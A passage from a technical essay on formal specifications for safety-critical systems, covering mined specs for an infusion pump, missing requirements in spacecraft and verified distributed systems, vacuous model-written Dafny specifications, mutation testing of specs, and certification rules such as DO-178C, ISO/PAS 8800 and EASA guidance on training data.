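- φ has at most n parts, where the user chooses n.
- No other formula that meets the first two conditions implies φ.

The last condition makes φ as strong as possible, and the size limit stops the learner from just listing the recordings. The table shows a possible result for two good pump traces and a limit of five parts. In this example, the learner can use the double arrow ↔, which counts as one part.

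| Formula | Recorded: nothing; blocked; stopped | Recorded: nothing; nothing; nothing | Not recorded: pump stops for an air bubble | Not recorded: line blocks, pump runs on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| G(b → X s) | accepts | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| G(b ↔ X s) | accepts | accepts | rejects | rejects |

The learner can't return the correct formula, G(b → X s), because G(b ↔ X s) also fits the recordings and implies it. The learner has avoided a specification that allows everything, but it may return one that forbids the pump from stopping for anything except a blockage. A recording of a stop for an air bubble would rule out G(b ↔ X s). More generally, the learner needs a good recording of every legitimate reason to stop.

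Some of those reasons are rare. If an event occurs in a fraction p of infusions, independently of one another, the probability that N recordings all miss it is

(1 − p)ᴺ

For an event that occurs once in 10,000 infusions, the chance that no recording includes it is about 37% with 10,000 recordings and 5% with 30,000. If no recording shows the pump stopping for a bubble, a monitor built on G(b ↔ X s) will raise a false alarm when the pump stops to protect the patient. With a weaker formula, the monitor will raise no alarm when a faulty pump fails to stop for a bubble.

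Recordings of failures would help, but collecting them from patients is dangerous. Engineers who stage a late stop on a test bench already know which failure worries them, and could probably write the requirement G(b → X s) in less time than staging it would take.

### What people forget to write

The main advantage of written specifications for completeness is that a person can write a rule about an event that has never happened. Spacecraft provide some evidence of how often people overlook events that matter.

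Lutz (1993), in *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical, embedded systems*, studied 87 safety-related software errors from the Voyager spacecraft and 122 from Galileo to learn why they weren't found until integration and system testing. According to a later summary, *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (2017), about half of the errors were in functions that existed but behaved wrongly. In others, the software left out a necessary operation, often a check that incoming data made sense. Errors in a condition or limit, like the pump's 100 psi, had a 73% chance of being safety-related.

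Lutz traced most of these errors to mistakes in understanding the requirements. Nearly half of the safety-related errors of this sort involved a requirement that nobody had identified. Errors that did not affect safety came more often from the design phase. Lutz recommended adding formal specifications to the ordinary-language ones and writing requirements for what the software should do in unexpected conditions.

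Formal notation can't supply a rule that a specification's writers never considered, and some rules become apparent only in use. Lutz and Mikulski report in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems* (2004) that engineers keep discovering requirements after deployment, especially in fields such as spacecraft. In *The role of software in spacecraft accidents* (2017), Leveson lists poor or missing specifications among the common factors in several software-related spacecraft accidents. Leveson also writes that in almost all software-related aerospace accidents, the software did what its designers intended, but the design was unsafe.

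The spacecraft errors show what people overlook in requirements generally. For formal specifications, there is more direct evidence from Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. They examined three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, whose developers had proved that groups of servers keep their data consistent. They found 16 bugs:

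| Where the bug was | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | The server could carry out one request twice and still pass verification |
| Verification tools | 3 | If the prover crashed, the build tool reported success for any program |
| Unverified code between the proved part and the operating system or network | 11 | A server deleted its old backup before it had safely written the new one |

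IronFleet's code discarded duplicate messages, but its specification did not require this. Networks sometimes deliver a message twice, so without this protection a server that keeps a count might add two when a client asked it to add one. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch the protection off, and the program still passed verification. If a pump's button sent its requests over a network, the same omission from the pump's specification could allow two boluses for one press.

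IronFleet's developers did not regard this as a bug. They said they had known about it and that their definition of consistency did not include it, but they added a comment to the code to make the limit clear.

The other specification bug was in a Chapar test program. One user uploads a photo and then a post about it, and anyone who can see the post should also be able to see the photo. The program was supposed to check that the photo was there. Instead, it checked for the post, in a branch that runs only if the post is there, so the check could never fail.

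The verified parts did much better than ordinary software. In more than eight months, Fonseca and colleagues found no mistakes in how the three systems implemented their protocols, the step-by-step rules by which servers agree. Users and developers of four widely used unverified systems reported 12 such mistakes in one year. The proofs prevented the errors they covered, and the remaining bugs were in what people had left out or assumed. Fonseca and colleagues warn that three systems and 16 bugs are a small sample to generalize from.

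CompCert, the verified C compiler, shows a similar pattern. An earlier study, which Fonseca and colleagues cite, used a tool called Csmith to test 11 compilers with random programs and found more than 325 bugs. Eleven of these were in CompCert, outside the part that its developers had verified. Such gaps may be common. Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* claims that formal specifications are rarely complete. Its example is Raft, a method for keeping servers consistent, whose specification covers only the core of the method. Antithesis sells software testing, so it has an interest in the claim.

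### Proofs about a model of the world

Most of the bugs in the three systems came from false assumptions about the network, the disk or the operating system. These assumptions are part of E, the description of the environment in Jackson's relation E, S ⊢ R. For a device that acts on the physical world, E also has to describe pressure, tubing and people.

AI safety researchers disagree about how much can be proved about a system's behavior in the physical world. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro have argued for AI systems with provable safety properties. Dalrymple and others have outlined an approach called guaranteed safe AI, in which a verifier checks a system against a safety specification and a mathematical model of its surroundings.

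Critics object that a proof applies only to a model of the world, and that nobody has a model accurate enough to support the strongest claims. NASA's engineers used a formal tool to check the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. The check ruled out certain faults in the program, but it did not cover the landing itself or a short circuit in the computer. One analysis attributes about a fifth of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software, so flawless programs would still leave about four-fifths of that risk.

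Biology is harder still, because proving that a DNA sequence can't harm anyone would require predicting its effects on a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, the leading simulations covered one deliberately simple cell for 20 minutes. Even with an accurate model, someone would have to confirm that the physical machine matches the one described in the proof.

Defenders of guaranteed safe AI reply that their claim is narrower than the one critics attack. Their examples include a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens, a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, and AI chips that work only in a permitted place or for a limited time. These are properties of a machine, and proving them does not require simulating the human body.

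The reply makes the proofs more feasible, but somebody still has to decide which pathogens go on the list, and the proof doesn't cover any they leave out. For a pump, engineers can prove that the software satisfies G(b → X s), but they can't prove that the patient is safe, because pressure may build up too slowly for the sensor to detect a blockage in time.

### Accepted without a postcondition

Sometimes the whole specification is missing. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce a published method for generating verified Python programs. The model writes each program in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, and a compiler then translates it into Python.

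On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, the model wrote ten programs per problem, and Dafny accepted 99.1% of them. Of the accepted programs, 94.7% had no postcondition, so Dafny had checked properties such as whether the program always finishes, but had not proved that its answers are right. Another 3.4% had a postcondition that didn't refer to a separately defined specification, and 1.9% had one that did.

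The prompt may explain much of this. Vempaty and colleagues copied it word for word from the original method, and its worked example has no postcondition. Instead, the example lists expected outputs for some sample inputs. Dafny assumes these outputs are right during verification and checks them only when the program runs. The model followed the example, so the result isn't evidence that Claude can't write postconditions. It does show that a high acceptance rate can be almost meaningless unless people also report what the verifier proved.

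The check that produced the 1.9% is crude. If a program has postconditions E₁ to Eₙ, it passes when

n ≥ 1 and some Eᵢ mentions a name defined in the separate specification

The check only looks for names, so it can reject complete specifications and accept incomplete ones. For a function that doubles a number x, the postcondition r = 2x is complete but fails because it mentions no outside definition. A program that should return the largest number in a list might refer to an outside definition called MaxCorrect, which requires only that the result not be negative. That program passes the check even if it returns 0 for [5, 3, 7].

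On two harder sets of Python problems, 2.7% and 2.3% of accepted programs passed the check. The share with any postcondition rose from 5.3% on HumanEval to 10.6% on the hardest set. Vempaty and colleagues say only a controlled comparison could separate the effect of the prompt from that of the problems.

They also tested their own system, which delivers a program as verified only if it passes the check. On two sets of problems in Rust, 11% and 15% of the fully verified programs still failed hidden tests. Weak specifications are one likely cause, but errors in the translation to Rust or in the tests could also explain the failures. For the second set, they examined the specifications of the 1,316 verified programs that had passed the hidden tests. They checked whether each precondition was equivalent to a reference and whether each postcondition accepted right outputs and rejected wrong ones.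 The specifications of only 535 programs (41%) passed every check, so a program that appears correct in testing can still have a specification that isn't good enough to show it is correct.

### Tests that expose weak specifications

Engineers can look for gaps by breaking the program on purpose. In mutation testing, a tool makes many small changes to the code, and the verifier checks each changed version, or mutant, against the specification. The score is

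mutants that the verifier rejects / all mutants

A mutant of the pump that stops late would still satisfy G(b → F s), and the engineer would see from this that the formula has no deadline.

Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that disables pieces of code at random. If the program still passes verification, the disabled code did something that the specification does not require. When they ran the tool on three functions in IronFleet, it rediscovered the specification's missing protection against duplicates after an average of 377, 18 and 8,015 attempts, respectively.

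Mutation scores can mislead, as *Spec-Harness* shows with a Java method that turns small letters into capitals and capitals into small letters, and leaves other characters alone. A language model wrote a specification that accepts only characters between "A" and "z" in the computer's character table. It requires a small letter to become some capital letter, not necessarily the right one, and for every other character it accepts any result. The precondition is therefore too strong, because it excludes valid inputs such as "+", and the postcondition is too weak. An existing benchmark, FormalBench, generates 33 mutants of the method, which give these scores:

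| Specification | Mutation score |
|---|---|
| Empty, accepts any result | 0.09 |
| The model's draft | 0.36 |
| The draft without its precondition | 0.39 |
| Exact postcondition for every character | 0.94 |

The scores rank the specifications correctly, but they don't identify what the model should fix. The exact specification can't score 1 because two of the mutants behave like the original. The empty one scores above 0 because the verifier failed to prove an unrelated range check in the changed code. In a larger comparison, only 27% of the rejected mutants had violated the postcondition. For the rest, the verifier ran out of time or could not prove something else.

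Spec-Harness tests a specification by changing the program's outputs rather than its code, as Lahiri proposed. It gives the verifier one input-output pair at a time and counts a verdict only if the verifier can prove that the specification accepts or rejects the pair. The evaluation covered 14,936 specifications that a verifier had accepted, most from models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and some from mining tools. Of these, 22.7% had no postcondition, and only 35.6% accepted at least three-quarters of the right outputs and rejected at least three-quarters of the wrong ones.

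The older tools did worst on this measure. Houdini, which starts with a long list of candidate conditions and drops those that the verifier refutes, had the highest acceptance rate, 94% on one of the two benchmarks, but only 2% of its specifications there met the three-quarters standard. The verifier never refutes a precondition, so Houdini keeps all of them, including ones that contradict each other. In 91% of its accepted specifications with a postcondition, the preconditions together ruled out every valid input, and a program with no valid inputs satisfies any postcondition. For a method that returns the absolute value of a number, Daikon typically reported that if the input is one of three recorded values, the result is one of three recorded results, which is true but leaves every other input unconstrained.

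Models can use such scores to improve their drafts. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, first worked with only the verifier's feedback and then with Spec-Harness scores as well. Judged by tests Codex had not seen, the share of tasks on which its specification met the three-quarters standard rose from 60% to 75% on one benchmark and from 25% to 41% on the other. Claude Code and a third agent improved less, and most of their gains could have been due to chance. Stronger postconditions are harder to prove, and on the second benchmark the share of Claude Code's specifications that the verifier accepted fell from 68% to 45%.

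The scores are only a rough guide. When two experienced Java programmers judged 100 specifications, the three-quarters standard agreed with them on 67.

Mutating the open PCA pump's code would not have revealed that the requirements lacked a limit on basal flow, because a program that followed them would have had no such limit to disable. Mutation can reveal a gap in the specification when the program does more than the specification requires, as in IronFleet, but not when the program has the same gap.

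Finding a shared gap takes information from outside both. Kiniry, Zimmerman and Hyland, in *Testing Library Specifications by Verifying Conformance Tests*, measure the usefulness of a specification as

tests that a verifier can prove from the specification / all tests

As with Swamy and Lahiri's small tests, the verifier works from the specification alone, without running the code. Kiniry and colleagues insist that people write the tests without looking at the specification, since tests generated from it would pass no matter how little it required. They developed the technique for Java's standard library, which has an official set of tests. They wrote a 23-line specification for one Java method that copies characters, and the official tests for that method run to about 450 lines.

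Pumps have no official test set of this kind, but a manufacturer could ask clinicians which situations are dangerous and write a test for each. A hundred such tests would make it much easier to compare a mined specification with a written one.

### Testing specifications on hazards found after release

Makers and regulators keep records of faults found only after a device was in use. Researchers could use these, instead of planted faults, to find out what engineers, miners and language models each leave out. They would choose perhaps ten older pumps and withhold everything learned after release. Engineers would work from the original requirements, miners from recordings made before release, and models from either or both. The models' prompts would have to ask for complete postconditions, or the results would be as hard to interpret as the 1.9% figure.

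For each hazard, the researchers would check whether a specification rejects a trace in which the hazard harms a patient, and they would again count the correct traces it rejects. Some models' training data may include accounts of well-known recalls, so at least some of the hazards should come from unpublished records or from faults reported after the models' training ended.

The most informative hazards would be those in neither the requirements nor the recordings. Miners should catch almost none of them. Engineers might catch some from experience, and models might catch some because their training text covers many other devices. If the models caught as many as the engineers without rejecting more correct behaviour, completeness would no longer be a reason to insist that people write the specification. If engineers and models caught different hazards, a pump maker would have good reason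 to use both.

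## What safety certifiers accept, and training data as a specification

Before a safety-critical product goes into service, its maker usually has to convince a regulator or an independent assessor that it is safe enough. Engineers call the maker's argument and evidence a safety case. The rules for safety cases require the maker to show where each requirement came from, how the maker used it and who checked it. They mostly don't distinguish between specifications composed by a person and those composed by an algorithm.

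### What DO-178C asks of a requirement

Civil aviation has some of the strictest rules. DO-178C (2011) sets out how to develop aircraft software that regulators in the US and Europe will approve. Software has a level from A to E, depending on how much harm a failure could do. According to the *Annual Report 2025* (2026) of EUROCAE, the body that writes European aviation standards, software whose failure could be catastrophic is level A on a large passenger aircraft but may be level C on many small ones.

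Suppose the same rules applied to the infusion pump, and an engineer proposed G(b → X s) as a software requirement. DO-178C would make four demands:

- **Source.** The formula must trace back to a system requirement, here that the pump does not go on pushing drug into a blocked line. DO-178C calls a requirement without such a parent "derived". The developer must give a reason for it and show it to the engineers who assess the system's safety.
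- **Traceability.** Engineers must be able to get from the formula to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and back again.
- **Review.** Somebody must check that the formula is accurate, precise enough to test, consistent with the other requirements and faithful to its parent.
- **Independence.** At level A, 30 of the 71 objectives call for a check by someone other than the person who did the work. At level C, only 5 of 62 do.

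A mining tool can't supply the parent requirement for a rule it mines. If the tool returns "the pump stops above 100 psi" and the parent requirement sets the limit at 10 psi, an engineer who traces the rule will find the mismatch. Tracing therefore gives some protection against the circularity of mined specifications, as long as the engineer doesn't write a parent to match the rule. The engineer could add a mined rule without a parent as a derived requirement, but the old pump's behavior is a weak reason for it.

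Mined requirements could also defeat one of DO-178C's other checks. Developers write tests from the requirements, then measure which parts of the code the tests ran. Code that never ran may do something that isn't in the requirements, such as a leftover maintenance mode that runs the motor at full speed. If that mode appears in a trace and a miner turns it into a requirement, developers will write a test that runs the code, and the coverage check will no longer flag it.

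DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, lets developers replace some tests and reviews with formal analysis. The notation must have an exact mathematical meaning, and the analysis must never report that a property holds when it might not. A learned formula can meet the condition on notation as easily as a written one. But where proofs replace the measurement of test coverage, the developer must also show that the requirements are complete, meaning that they specify an output for every input condition. The open PCA pump's requirements might well pass this check despite lacking a limit on basal flow, because they do specify what to do when the total dose nears the maximum, which is to refuse the bolus and continue the basal flow.

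*The Use of Formal Methods*, a chapter on improving IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, proposes checking that the requirements rule out every dangerous behaviour that can be described in the terms they use. This check could have caught the gap. The pump's requirements already refer to a total dose and a maximum, so their writers would have had to decide whether basal flow may exceed that maximum.

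IEC 61508 "highly recommends" formal methods for the most critical software. The chapter objects that this is too vague, because a summer intern's proof might count even if the intern had misstated the requirements. ISO 26262, which adapts IEC 61508 for cars, also requires developers to trace each safety requirement to its source and its tests, but recommends formal notation less strongly.

### Four roles for a learned specification

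How much certifiers would demand of a mined or model-drafted specification depends on how much the safety case relies on it.

| Role | What the maker would have to show | Mined | Model-drafted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate for review | A person linked each rule to a requirement and another person checked it | Suitable, but many rules will have no source | Suitable, if the model started from the requirements |
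| Regression check between versions | Little, if it replaces no required test | Well suited | Possible |
| Runtime monitor that can intervene | The same as for other safety-critical software | Only after review | Only after review |
| Sole requirement | That the tool which produced it is reliable | No | Not at present |

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) makes a similar distinction for AI tools. EASA (2026) suggests that a tool may not need qualification (evidence that it is reliable) if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. If a safety-related activity relies on the output without that check, the tool needs qualification to a level that matches the risk.

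Neither miners nor language models seem close to qualifying as the source of a sole requirement, because many of the conditions Daikon reports are wrong or irrelevant, and language models often fail to draft a faithful specification. Using their output as candidate requirements is much easier to justify, but it depends on reviewers checking the candidates fully. Students accepted many of Daikon's wrong invariants, and reviewers like them would not provide a full check.

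ELISA, a Linux Foundation project on the use of Linux in safety-critical systems, argues that people can't do all the checking by hand. Its *Applying AI to safety critical product development* (2026) estimates that the thousands of documents and other work products in a project form tens of millions of pairs, and that comparing them all would take tens of thousands of engineering days. The arithmetic is right, since 5,000 items make about 12.5 million pairs, but trace links show reviewers which pairs belong together. Reviewers could still miss contradictions between distant parts, such as the open PCA pump's two delays for one alarm. A model could usefully search for those even if it were often wrong, because a person can quickly dismiss a false report. ELISA's nearer goal is to have AI help review requirements, with generation coming later.

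Models can also help with traceability. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, want every generated specification to carry a record of its origin, its assumptions and the checks it has passed. They describe TARGET, a system in which a language model translates traffic rules into a small formal language. Other software checks the translation and builds test scenarios from it, so an engineer can trace each test back to a traffic rule.

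A runtime monitor's rules need more care if the monitor can intervene. In the Simplex arrangement that Zheng and colleagues recommend, a monitor watches a complex controller and switches control to a simple, verified one when it detects danger. If the monitor's rule is too strong, it will switch needlessly, and if the rule is too weak, the complex controller will stay in charge when it shouldn't. A needless stop by a pump's monitor would leave a patient in pain. A monitor that only records violations for engineers to read could use unreviewed mined rules, though they would cause false alarms.

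### When nobody can write the formula

The discussion so far assumes that there is a rule to trace. But a car's emergency braking system has to recognise pedestrians in camera images, and nobody knows how to define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. Seshia, Desai and colleagues call a formal specification of such tasks "very hard, if not impossible" in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*.

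Developers instead collect images, pay people to mark the pedestrians and train a neural network on the marked images. exida, a company that certifies safety-critical products, states in its 2025 slides that the training data specifies the model's behaviour. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) quotes the slogan "data is the new specification".

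The case for using training data as a specification is that people can recognise a pedestrian without a definition. They will label someone on crutches or in a carnival costume as a pedestrian, even though a written definition might leave that person out. Some functions may also be impossible without machine learning, and EASA notes that certain AI applications improve safety in ways that conventional methods could not.

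Labelled data also yields a number that safety engineers already use. Let N(x) be the network's answer for image x, f(x) the right answer, and p(x) the probability that the car encounters x. The error rate is

the sum of p(x) over all images x for which N(x) ≠ f(x)

Bensalem and colleagues point out that this error rate equals the probability of failure on demand in IEC 61508. A team can estimate it from images kept out of training. If the network gets all of n independent test images right, the team can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n. Showing a rate below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 images without a mistake.

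That calculation is only as accurate as p(x) and f(x), so the test images have to resemble what the car will encounter, and the labels have to be right.

### Covering the operating conditions

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a system is supposed to work. EASA's 2024 guidance calls for test data that covers the whole ODD "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness", but doesn't specify how to show this. In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) propose showing coverage by dividing each quantity in the ODD into small ranges, removing combinations of ranges that can't matter, and requiring at least one test in every combination that remains.

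Their example is VerticalCAS, an experimental system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. It has five inputs: the difference in altitude, the two aircraft's vertical speeds, the time until they are closest, and the previous advice.

| Step | Combinations left |
|---|---|
| Divide all five inputs into ranges | 55,296,000 |
| Ignore the previous advice and assume the other aircraft flies level | 192,000 |
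| Remove cases where the aircraft are too far apart vertically to collide in time, or are already separating | 76,416 |

To decide which aircraft are too far apart, Stefani and colleagues calculate the greatest altitude difference, in feet, that could still lead to a near collision:

h = min(1500, 100 + 53.3t)

where t is the number of seconds left and 53.3 feet per second is the fastest climb or descent. With 10 seconds left, they can ignore any aircraft more than about 633 feet above or below.

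They then checked 1.97 million rows of data from their earlier work on the system. These fell into only 2,001 of the 76,416 combinations, or 2.6%, so a very large dataset can leave most of the ODD untested. The earlier work had not aimed for coverage, so the low figure doesn't show that full coverage is infeasible. The method also lists the missing combinations, which engineers can turn into new tests.

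Even testing all 76,416 combinations would leave gaps. Most of the reduction to that number came from assuming that the other aircraft flies level, so no combination covers one that is climbing or descending. Stefani and colleagues also treat aircraft that are already separating as harmless, but bad advice could turn one back towards the other. They acknowledge, too, that one test in a combination doesn't show that the network behaves correctly throughout it.

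Pedestrians are much harder to cover. If an engineer listed just ten features of a street scene, such as light, rain and clothing, with five values each, there would be almost 10 million combinations. The list would still omit any feature that nobody had thought of.

### Wrong labels and failures without a clause

People sometimes disagree about what is in an image. Bensalem and colleagues treat this disagreement as part of the error that no amount of training can remove, although better data collection can reduce it. Suppose 30% of labellers disagree with the majority about each of 2% of images. Whatever the network answers for those images, at least 30% of labellers would call it wrong, so its error rate against a randomly chosen labeller can't fall below 0.6%. For its most critical functions, IEC 61508 allows less than one failure in 10,000 demands, or 0.01%. Many of the disagreements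 might be harmless, such as those over a face on a poster, but they add as much to the error rate as disagreements over a child half hidden by a parked car.

Mistakes that labellers share are more dangerous than individual ones. If their instructions lead them all to skip people in wheelchairs, a network that ignores wheelchair users can still get a perfect score on the test images. Similarly, checking a pump's code against its specification won't reveal an error if both use the same wrong figure of 100 psi.

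When a network fails to detect someone, engineers also have no written clause to correct. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of a draft aviation standard, acknowledges that the detailed design produced by machine learning "is not directly traceable to functional needs". If the network misses a man pushing a bicycle at night, engineers can add similar images to the training data and retrain it, but retraining can change its output for other images, so they have to repeat the earlier tests.

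Developers can trace a network's mistake part of the way to its cause. NASA's software handbook calls for traceability across all AI artifacts, which would include datasets. A team could link every image to a data requirement, such as "at least 2,000 images of people with bicycles at night". If the network made a mistake about such a person and the dataset contained only 40 of these images, the shortage would be a likely cause. If the dataset contained 5,000, the team could trace the mistake no further, because nobody can read the reason for it in the network's weights.

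### Specifying the vehicle instead of the pedestrian

Seshia and colleagues suggest writing the formula for the whole vehicle. For automatic emergency braking, they give the signal temporal logic formula

G(car moving → distance to object > Δ)

where Δ is a minimum safe distance. This formula doesn't depend on how the car recognises objects, and a safety engineer can trace it to a hazard. It still needs work. A car that never moves satisfies it, while a slow, careful car violates it if a pedestrian walks up and touches the door. The engineers would have to add assumptions about how other people behave.

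The vehicle's requirement can show which of the network's mistakes matter. A car travelling at 14 metres per second that brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs 14² / (2 × 7) = 14 metres to stop. If it takes half a second to react, it covers another 7 metres. If Δ is 2 metres, the network must therefore report a stationary pedestrian in the car's path by the time the car is 23 metres away. Missing the pedestrian at 60 metres is harmless if the network reports them in time. But the network still has no definition of a pedestrian. Seshia and colleagues likewise describe the constraints they derive for the network as a guide to where to look for failures, rather than as a specification.

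Engineers can also specify some properties of the network itself. One is robustness, which in a simple form means that a small change δ to an image x must not change the answer:

|δ| < β → N(x + δ) = N(x)

where β is the largest change that counts as small. Another is that moving a car sideways within the image should not affect whether the network detects it. These properties are precise enough for a verifier, but they are too weak alone. A network that always answers "no pedestrian" satisfies both.

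In *Exploring Requirement Specification for Software that Learns* (2024), NASA researchers Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues analysed 770 requirements from missions and industrial projects that use AI and extracted 14 patterns. Many of the requirements involve probabilities, for example that the software must estimate a quantity to within a certain margin with a certain confidence.

One of their examples is TaxiNet, which uses camera images to keep an aircraft near the centre line of a runway as it taxis. The aircraft must stay within a set distance of the centre line 95% of the time, and must never leave the runway. Both requirements concern the aircraft's position, so an engineer can test them without defining what a centre line looks like. But "95% of the time" is ambiguous. It could allow an aircraft to stray briefly on every run, or for the whole of one run in 20. Mavridou and colleagues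 are extending NASA's FRET tool to translate requirements that include probabilities into logic, which should force engineers to choose one meaning.

In *AutoSpec*, Jin, Liao and colleagues (2024) try to turn labelled data back into readable rules. A decision tree divides the inputs into boxes and gives the range of outputs in the data for each box. This works better for systems with a few meaningful inputs, such as network speed, than for systems that take pixels. Each rule also comes with a statistical guarantee. For a rule that is 97% accurate on 50,000 examples, they calculate with 95% confidence that its true accuracy is at least 96.45%.

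The guarantee is weaker than it looks because AutoSpec counts every example outside a rule's box as correct. A rule that applies to 1% of the examples and is wrong about all of them therefore has an accuracy of 99%. The calculation also assumes that the rule was chosen before seeing the examples, but AutoSpec derives the rule from them. A certifier should ask for the error rate inside each box, measured on examples that AutoSpec did not use to derive the rules.

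### The rules for data in late 2026

Carmakers can already work from ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), which covers AI in the safety-related electronics of ordinary road vehicles. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) explains that developers derive dataset requirements from the AI system's safety requirements, then manage the data through a life cycle that runs from design to validation and maintenance.

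*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists the properties the data should have, including accuracy, completeness, representativeness, traceability and independence. Independence here means that no information leaks between datasets, as it would if frames from the same drive were in both the training and the test data. According to All About Industries' *Creating trust in AI driven vehicles*, makers must also keep monitoring safety with field data after the sale. ISO/PAS 8800 excludes specific guidance on software tools that use AI, according to the scope published in BSI's *Road vehicles safety and artificial intelligence*, so it offers little help to a carmaker that uses a language model to draft formal specifications.

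In aviation, the rules were still proposals in September 2026. EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025, and Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply them to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA published a new draft of its technical guidance that extends it to reinforcement learning and more autonomous systems, with comments due by 12 August. EASA wants developers to control how they collect, select and label data, and to show that the data is representative of the conditions in which the system will operate.

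SAE International and EUROCAE are jointly writing the industry's own standard, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. The first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and in June 2026 EUROCAE was aiming to publish the standard in the third quarter of that year. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), a paper on hardware for neural networks, expects EASA to recognise the standard as a way to comply with the coming rules.

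The draft that SAE International and EUROCAE presented in August 2025 sets system-level requirements for performance and data quality. It allows only supervised learning (learning from labelled examples), and the model must stop learning before it enters service. It also excludes software above level C. On a large passenger aircraft, the standard would therefore not cover a network whose failure could be catastrophic, however good its data.

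These documents allow labelled data to convey the details of the task, such as what counts as a pedestrian, and none of them requires a definition in logic. But they tie the data to safety or system requirements written by people.

### Trying it where the formula is known

Nobody can count all the cases in which a pedestrian dataset specifies the wrong behaviour, because there is no formula for the right behaviour to compare it with. Researchers could start with a function that has a formula, such as the pump's 10 psi rule. They could give a team thousands of pressure recordings marked "blocked" or "clear" but keep the rule secret. The team would train a network and meet every data requirement in ISO/PAS 8800 and the aviation drafts. The researchers would then search for recordings on which the network and the rule disagree. They could repeat this with some labels wrong and some conditions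 missing from the data, to see which faults the required checks catch.

If serious disagreements survived the checks even for one pressure threshold, there would be little reason to trust the same checks for pedestrians. Success there would be weaker evidence, because a street is far more complicated than a pressure reading. Carmakers would therefore also need to publish, before release, how often they expect the network to miss pedestrians in each condition, such as rain at night. Independent observers would later compare those predictions with recordings from the road, labelled by people who had not worked on the original data. If the predictions held for several manufacturers, including in rare conditions, certifiers would have good grounds to let data specify this part of the requirement. If the misses clustered in conditions that the makers had counted as covered, certifiers should insist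 on a backup that can stop the car without relying on the network.
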